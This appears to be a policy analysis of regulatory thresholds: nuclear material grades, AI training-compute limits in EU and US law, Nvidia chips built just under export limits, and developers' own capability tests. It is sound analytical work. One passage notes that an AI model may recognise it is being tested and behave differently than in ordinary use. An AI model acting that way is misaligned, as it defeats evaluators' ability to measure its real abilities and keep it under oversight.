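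| Question | Plutonium grade | Plutonium-238 exemption | 20 percent uranium line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard differ across the line? | Weak: official assessments found every normal grade usable in weapons | Strong: exempt material is too hot to be much use in a bomb | Disputed: five specialists put the danger point at about 12 percent |
| Can the operator set the value? | Weak: the refuelling date largely determines the grade | Strong: no ordinary refuelling schedule comes near 80 percent | Weak for enrichment plants, stronger for reactors that buy their fuel |
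| What does changing it cost? | Mixed: lost electricity and wasted fuel, but a government can cover the loss and breeder reactors may avoid it | Strong: an owner would need about four times as much plutonium-238 as ordinary plutonium | Mixed: fairly low for a country with an enrichment plant, very high for one without |
| Would outsiders see the change? | Mixed: a light-water reactor must shut down, but some other types refuel while running | Strong: a government must ask the IAEA for the exemption | Mixed: inspectors would need access to the enrichment plant |
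| How long is the warning time? | Weak: one to three months for plutonium in used fuel and one to three weeks once separated, whatever the grade | Strong: the exempt material would not lead to a practical weapon | Disputed: 3 to 12 months officially, but possibly days for fuel near the line |

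## Training-compute thresholds and what developers can change

Several AI laws set thresholds for training compute, much as inspectors use the 20 percent enrichment line for uranium. A developer knows the threshold before it designs a model, and it has a lot of control over the compute used because it chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the training methods. How much this control matters depends on how closely training compute corresponds to what the model can do.

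### The figures in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is not dangerous despite the compute, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act.

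The total covers the computation that builds up a model's abilities before release. The Act's preamble names pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow a developer to estimate the total from how long its chips ran or from the model's design, with an error of up to 30 percent. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

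President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a figure ten times higher, requiring developers to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the figure at 10^23, so the administration evidently did not think one number suited every kind of hazard. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law.

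California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Developers of such models must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, while smaller developers have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

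### Estimating the total

A language model consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

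training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The model would cross it at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

Nobody would expect 13 percent more text to turn a safe model into a dangerous one. The law's threshold cannot reliably separate the two models anyway, because they differ by well under the 30 percent error the Commission accepts.

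Ordinary engineering can also lower the count. To save money, many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters enter the formula. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time takes about the same training compute per token as the smaller model above, though it can store more of what it learns.

An outsider can roughly check a developer's training compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A cloud company that rents out the chips would know how many the developer used and for how long, even if it knew nothing about the model.

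### The case for compute as a filter

Epoch AI's 2025 critique of compute rules, written with Google DeepMind staff, still accepted the usual case for compute as an early, checkable filter. It added that compute figures mean much the same thing across companies, and it expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. A filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not predict how dangerous each one is.

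The case for using a compute threshold as a filter is stronger when the tests it triggers are quick and inexpensive. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold loses some time and money on tests, but the law may not require anyone to test a dangerous model that falls below it. A regulator who worries mainly about missing dangerous models would therefore set the threshold low and keep the first duties light, perhaps a notification and a short set of tests, with heavier duties only for models that do badly on those tests.

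Many critics accept this limited role. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, Ansari (2026) calls training thresholds a useful first screen but not a complete system of control. Even researchers whom Ansari describes as more sympathetic to thresholds want regulators to combine them with tests of ability and monitoring after release. Critics and supporters disagree mostly about how much the thresholds miss, which depends on what developers can do without adding much to a model's counted training compute.

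### Reasoning training

Reasoning training rewards a pre-trained model for working through problems step by step to a correct answer. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had gone through this extra training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI judged that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference.

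The developer of the model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add a reasoning stage of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and reach 9.9 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold of 10^25. That stage might improve the model enormously, whereas training on another two trillion tokens of ordinary text would improve it only slightly but put it over the threshold.

Two things weaken the OpenAI comparison. Epoch AI's best guess was that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had not published how much compute the extra training took. The model also took longer to produce each answer, so training accounts for only part of the gain. A result from the Chinese company DeepSeek is cleaner because it follows one model through its training. R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71 percent after it. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute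 as the model's pre-training.

A fifth is below the one-third threshold for modifications in the Commission's guidelines. A company that gave similar training to another developer's model would generally not become responsible for the result under EU law, even though it had transformed what the model could do. But both examples concern mathematics and science questions, so they do not show how much the same training adds to a model's ability to help with other tasks, such as a cyberattack.

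In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected that reasoning might soon account for most training compute. This growth would partly correct the compute count, because the EU and California both include reinforcement learning. A developer that used as much compute on reasoning as on pre-training would have double the total from pre-training alone, which might put it over a threshold. The laws would still give every operation the same weight, even though an operation used for reasoning might add far more ability than one used for pre-training.

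### Distillation and synthetic data

In the form of distillation that Epoch AI describes, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the intermediate outputs of a large "teacher", which show the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the single token that came next in a text, so the student can learn faster.

DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. It was a small language model, and students of today's largest models may not retain as much of their teachers' performance. Distillation has nevertheless become common among leading developers. Meta, for instance, distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers usually distill models for commercial reasons, since smaller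 models are faster and cheaper to run.

Producing a student model takes computation to train the teacher, run the teacher to generate its outputs, and train the student. The laws usually count only the last. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its student took 5 × 10^24. The student's training compute is half the EU threshold, though much of its capability comes from a teacher trained with five times the threshold.

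If one company trained both models, regulators know about the teacher and can ask what else the company has made from it. They know much less if another company trained the student. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, before amendments brought the law closer to California's, by also covering models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Such a rule is based on the source of the student's ability rather than the size of its training run, but regulators need to be able to find out which model was the teacher.

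Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce training material for its phi-4 model, and generating it took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Phi-4 is known for relying on synthetic data, so the share for most models would be smaller. The EU counts this compute towards the new model's total, while Biden's order did not.

It is also becoming less clear what counts as generating data. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained partly in practice environments that other models had built, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to choose and clean up training text, or to add missing steps to mathematics problems. A legislator could list all these uses of compute, but the list could be incomplete within a year because developers had invented another.

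Most reinforcement learning also requires a way to judge the model's answers. Developers often train a separate reward model for this, and may generate millions of sample answers to do so. In July 2025 an OpenAI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, and OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models. According to Epoch AI, the compute rules did not count any of the compute used to build such models.

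### Tools and compute spent at use

A developer can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code program lets the company's Claude models use external tools and databases, which makes them much better at programming. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's o3 model did significantly better with tools than without them.

Users can also get more out of a model by paying for more computation, either to let it reason for longer or to run it many times on one problem and pick the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. These figures illustrate the principle and are not a measured exchange rate. If they are even roughly right for some tasks, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's figure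 could match one trained with ten times that figure on those tasks.

Whoever uses the model pays for the extra computation. A company that answers millions of questions a day cannot afford hours of computation on each one, so developers still have a reason to train larger models. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer may be willing to pay for those hours. Training compute could therefore become a worse guide to what a determined user can achieve, even if it remains a good guide to which products are best for everyday use.

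### What each law counts

The table compares three of the rules. California's text names some kinds of training and adds "other material modifications", so lawyers could argue about the items it does not name.

| Use of computation | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 (revoked) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reasoning training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
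| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not counted | Not named |
| Training the teacher for distillation | Not usually counted | Not counted | Not named |
| Training reward models | Not counted, according to Epoch AI | Not counted | Not named |
| Running the model after release | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Counting all compute would create other errors. If a student model's total included its teacher's training, a model small enough to run on a phone would count as one of the largest in the world because it had learned from one. If the total included use after release, it would depend on popularity, so a harmless chatbot with a hundred million users would soon pass any threshold while a dangerous model with ten users would stay below it. Developers would also lose one of the main advantages of measuring training compute, which is that they can know the figure in advance.

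The narrower count is easier to work with, but it measures only the compute used in a model's own training. A legislature that chooses it needs another way to find small models trained with the help of powerful ones, and to notice when new tools make an old model more dangerous.

### The 2026 argument over 10^25

By late 2026 the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was far below the largest training runs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was objecting to a proposal to use the same threshold in American federal law, because he thought it would cover developers of much less capable models. He argued that the rule would favour the companies that were already ahead, since rich companies could absorb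 the costs more easily than small ones.

He made these remarks on 30 November 2026, the day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay calling for federal legislation. Amodei proposed risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside AI companies and limits on the speed of AI development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that Amodei was asking the government to impose his proposals on every leading developer.

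Anthropic (2026) had also proposed the 10^25 figure in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt, however much compute it used to train its model.

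The company later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October after a leak. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Sacks attacked the draft the next day, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

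His objection would be serious against a law that used the compute figure alone, because computing gets cheaper, and a training run that only a few companies could afford in 2023 may be affordable for many by 2030. The objection is much weaker against the June framework, because a company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can afford to test its models. The financial conditions spare small companies from paperwork, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's.

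A low compute threshold does not make a law strict, either. Safety advocates criticised the same draft as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objected that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, so a federal law could cover models with a tenth of the compute that California requires and still protect the public less.

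*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three other serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency set bounds on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious candidate. A compute bound would limit what a developer may do, not just set the point at which its duties begin, so developers would have a much stronger reason to find abilities that the compute count misses.

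### Whether to raise or lower the figure

If a threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, Sacks's comparison is a good reason to raise it. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, four to five times a year, any fixed threshold will fall behind. One set level with the largest pre-training runs would be 64 to 125 times too low after three years.

But being behind the leaders does not make a model safe. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous after a competitor had trained one with 10^27. For hazards of this kind, regulators need to know what a model can do, which they cannot learn from its distance from the frontier. Anthropic says it based its figure on the current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. That is a better basis, though checking the figure would require test results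 for models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

Improvements in training are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given ability then takes less compute. Anthropic's framework accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense. It also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Legislators cannot raise one number to keep up with the largest models and also lower it to account for better training, so they have to decide whether to supervise the leading companies or find every model above some level of danger.

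The EU faces the same choice, and the researchers whose work Ansari reviews disagree about what it should do. Erben and colleagues propose a method for defining, measuring and updating the compute total under the AI Act. Hooker doubts that any such total is reliable, because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing and a larger total does not always mean a greater risk. Watson would combine compute with other factors that affect a model's capabilities.

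Ansari goes further and calls it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. This is right in the sense that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, as the evidence on reasoning and tools shows, but it does not mean that the amount of compute no longer matters. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to appear where developers spend the most. These examples are compatible with that, since a developer can combine a very large training run with all the other methods.

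Epoch AI also doubted that updating the threshold would be enough. A legislature could keep up with more efficient pre-training by lowering the threshold every year or two, but developers have also added new methods, and researchers do not know how much each contributes or how the methods affect one another. Good reasoning training, for example, may depend on a strong pre-trained model and a good reward model. A regulator who wanted to count reasoning operations more heavily would not know how much weight to give them.

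### Staying under the line

How much a developer must give up to avoid a compute threshold depends on how far its planned model exceeds it. A company planning a 10^27 FLOP model would have to cut its training compute by 99 percent to get below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and would almost certainly lose more by doing so than it would spend on complying. A company planning a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model would have to cut only 17 percent, and might recover the lost ability through better reasoning training or distillation from a good teacher model.

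The 2025 figures from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind show that developers can do this, but they do not show models clustering just below a legal threshold. Such clustering would be hard to detect because relatively few models come near 10^25, developers often do not publish their totals, and each estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

A large training run is fairly visible because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks and the company that owns them keeps records. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud companies identify their large customers and help governments verify what those customers are doing. Deliberate concealment of training should be handled through audits and penalties. The other changes are harder to see even when nobody is hiding anything. A short reasoning stage needs far less hardware than pre-training, and a new set of tools needs no training run. A customer who runs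 a model many times on one dangerous problem may look to a cloud company much like a customer with many ordinary questions.

Warning time varies in the same way. If a developer tells the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations, officials may have weeks or months before the model is finished. They may have no notice when someone improves a model already in use. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because people unconnected to the original developer can add reasoning training or tools.

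More frequent reporting would help with models that stay under their developers' control. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months, and more often if AI progress accelerates. In 2025, the compute used for reasoning training grew more than tenfold within six months.

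## Chips designed to fit under export limits

Chip makers, unlike many AI developers, publish the figures on which legal limits are based, so outsiders can see when a company designs a product around a limit. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China according to their performance, and Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, has repeatedly made versions for China that fell just under the limits. This was legal, and the successive rules and chip specifications show how the government and Nvidia responded to each other.

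### The 2022 limits and the A800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first set the limits in a 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The government wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, and officials would normally refuse the licence.

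Officials scored a chip's arithmetic by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so this multiplication makes scores for different number lengths roughly comparable. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The limit for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

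Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it only just met both conditions. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic at the same speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one figure. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so Nvidia could not have avoided it with a software setting that customers could reverse.

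In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its data speed was again 400 gigabytes a second.

The slower connection mattered most for training large models. Developers divide that work among many chips, which have to keep exchanging results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. The slower connection makes little difference to a job that fits on one chip. Developers can also avoid much of the delay by keeping the chips calculating while data moves between them. DeepSeek used this technique to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and then built R1-Zero from V3.

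### The 2023 rule

A year after the first limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that they had missed some chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It does not name any products, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

The new rule dropped the data-speed condition. Any chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which covered both of Nvidia's Chinese versions.

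Officials also anticipated that a company could get around a limit on the total score by selling several small chips, instead of one large one, for the buyer to combine. The rule therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had divided it into three equal chips, each would have scored only 1,664, but the rule would still have covered them because their density would have remained about 6.0.

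| Processing score | Performance density | Rule for data-centre chips going to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to less than 4,800 | 1.6 to less than 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |
| 1,600 to less than 4,800 | 3.2 to less than 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |

Where the rule required advance notice, officials had 25 days to review the sale and could block it. Chips that scored below 4,800 were exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, so part of the test depended on how a company described its product. Dividing the A100 into four chips would also have avoided the limits, because each would have scored 1,248, below every threshold in the table. But the buyer would have needed four times as many chips and a way to connect them.

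### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. It has the same area as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor advance notice under the 2023 rule. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs (Correct)* (2025) describes it as part of a product line that Nvidia explicitly designed to comply with the earlier restrictions.

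The table compares it with the earlier chips, using Nvidia's specifications. Memory speed is how fast a chip can read from its attached memory, and the 2022 and 2023 rules did not limit it.

| Chip | Processing score | Performance density | Data exchange with other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
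| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H20 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which makes it a poor substitute for the H100 in training. But it exchanges data with other chips as fast as the H100 does, because the government had dropped the condition that led Nvidia to slow this exchange on the A800 and H800. The H20's memory is also faster than the H100's.

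Memory speed matters for inference, which means running a trained model. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the parameters involved. If they take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and the H100 at most 48, so the supposedly weaker H20 can answer faster. This advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Verdict (2025) also reported that the H20 was suitable for inference.

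The 2023 export rule focused on training, but the H20 was good at running trained models. That strength became more valuable as developers learned to improve answers by letting models reason for longer.

### Whether weaker chips were the intended result

The government may have wanted companies to design chips this way. The 2023 rule describes the original controls as "a calibrated approach" that was not meant to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". A ban on all AI chip sales to China would not have needed such detailed limits, or a middle category in which most sales might go ahead after a short review. On this view, Nvidia kept its Chinese customers and China got worse chips, as the government intended.

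There was also a commercial reason to allow weaker products. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap American companies left. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage.

This argument works much better for the H20 than for the A800. The H20 lacks most of the H100's arithmetic performance, which is what the 2023 rule was meant to limit. The A800 lost some data-transfer speed but no arithmetic performance, and within a year the government decided it was too close to the controlled chips.

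The H20 is still a doubtful success for the export limits if they were meant to restrict what China could do with AI, and not only what it could train. The surveillance and military planning that worried officials in 2022 depend on running models as well as training them, and a limit on arithmetic speed alone left China largely able to run them.

### Licensing reversals in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's administration initially took the stricter view. In April, the government told Nvidia that the company now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a filing to investors (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its speed of data exchange or a combination of the two. Officials had brought back a measure they dropped in 2023 and added one they had never used. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese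 supercomputer. The restriction also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to Fortune (2025).

Designing so close to the export limit was expensive. The H20 brought in $4.6 billion that quarter, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, but the company also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, as Nvidia (2025) told investors in May. Nvidia had made the chip for one market and could not easily sell it elsewhere. A company that expects the government to tighten the limit has a reason to design further below it, or to make a chip it can also sell in other countries.

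Within months, in July 2025, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 and faster memory, is well within both limits.

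In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, which has a score of 2,368, and nine months later it was willing to consider a chip with a score of about 15,800. Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, but no technical discovery about the H20 explains such a large change. The limits also reflected trade policy and the government's view of competition with China, both of which could change much faster than the hardware.

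The January rule did make the measurements more reliable. In 2022 officials had accepted the highest performance the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. This was sensible while companies wanted to advertise the fastest possible chip, but a company whose chip must stay below a limit has a reason to understate its performance. The new rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chip's performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The buyer also had to show that it had adequate security procedures, a condition that Nvidia could not meet by changing the chip.

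### Controlling who uses the computing power

A rule based on the buyer is harder to avoid by redesigning the product. The 2023 rule already required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, including their operations and subsidiaries in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that officials confirmed this in May 2026, after some confusion over whether the requirement still applied.

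But a company does not have to own a chip to use it. It can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre that somebody else owns, and the chips never have to enter China or belong to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the government wanted to bring its controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".)

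The resulting rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will consider each application individually.

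The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already supplying these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one if they want to continue. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The government exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat.

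The controls on access still needed a numerical limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the limit at a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. If each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would need more than a year to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU's training-compute rule applies. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit at one data centre could still do a lot with the chips, but could not quickly train a model with that much compute there.

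The limit applies to one data centre, or to several linked to share work and data as a single system. If it didn't cover linked data centres, an owner could have avoided it by dividing a large data centre into smaller ones, much as a chip maker could divide a large chip. Truly separate data centres may still each fall below the limit. Separate data centres would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but would work better for running many copies of a finished model.

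The performance limits on individual chips still matter, because the rule covers only chips in the controlled categories. A data centre could presumably use chips that fall below the 2023 limits and rent them to Chinese customers without a licence under this rule. It would need many more chips to do the same computation, and would pay for the extra space and electricity.

Companies were already considering how to adapt on the day the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether the government might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also suggested that companies question the 12 million limit and the method of adding data centres together in comments to the government, which are due by 19 January 2027.

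## Capability thresholds tested by the developer

A capability threshold is based on what a finished model can do, while a chip's processing score and a model's training compute describe what goes into an AI system. A good capability test will find dangerous abilities that a compute count misses, such as those a developer distils into a small model or produces by adding reasoning training to an old model. Compute can still help as a first filter for choosing which models to test.

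A capability threshold looks more valid, but the developer controls more of the measurement. An AI company usually writes its own threshold, chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and interprets the result. A reactor owner could choose when to refuel but could not change the definition of plutonium-240.

### What the companies' thresholds trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, the company promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

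OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, and puts its threshold for automated cyberattacks at High. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at Critical it needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Before publicly releasing a model that reaches one, the company needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk enough.

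OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI set its High level at a model that would help each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer could, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind look at how fast AI is progressing overall. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they had crossed their research thresholds, even if both applied their own rules correctly.

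A company can also change what happens when it crosses a threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

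Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The argument about competitors is serious, but outsiders now have a weaker promise than the original. GovAI also notes that AI laws in California, New York and the EU build on company frameworks, so how companies define their thresholds can matter well beyond their own models.

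### Drawing out a model's abilities

Developers test a biological weapons threshold with safer substitutes for the decisive experiment, which would be to give the model to amateurs and see whether they succeed in making a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers have to judge what the substitute results imply about the real danger.

Developers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a task when asked once but succeed when the tester words the request better, provides tools or allows more attempts. Suppose a model completes a task in 20 percent of attempts. If a tester allows ten independent attempts and can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the developer's warning level were 50 percent, the model would be below it with one attempt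 and above it with ten. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Anthropic ran into this problem early. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapse in its public history of the policy and says it judged the risk of having seriously underestimated the models to be low. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding the problem themselves.

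Weak elicitation lowers a model's score without making the model safer. It may happen without bad faith, for example when a team runs out of time before a release date. Training a model without the knowledge needed to make a weapon would reduce both the score and the danger.

The 2024 revision also loosened the rules for testers. The first policy specified how much computation to use for elicitation and required a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Under the new version, testers had to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary and estimate the margin informally. The revision also dropped tests fixed in advance and instead required the company to make the case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

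Anthropic had good technical reasons for making the rule flexible. Test methods go out of date quickly, a fixed test may miss a new danger, and the company said the science was too immature to support precise margins. But the flexible rule depends much more on the developer's judgement and leaves outsiders fewer definite requirements to check.

Unlike plutonium, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

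### Stronger protections before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed weaker protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger through testing, so it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

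If a developer has to act only on proof of danger, a poor test that proves nothing saves it money. Requiring evidence of safety instead removes part of this benefit, because the same test would leave the developer having to add protections. The developer still has to elicit the model's abilities properly, because a misleadingly low score could pass for evidence of safety.

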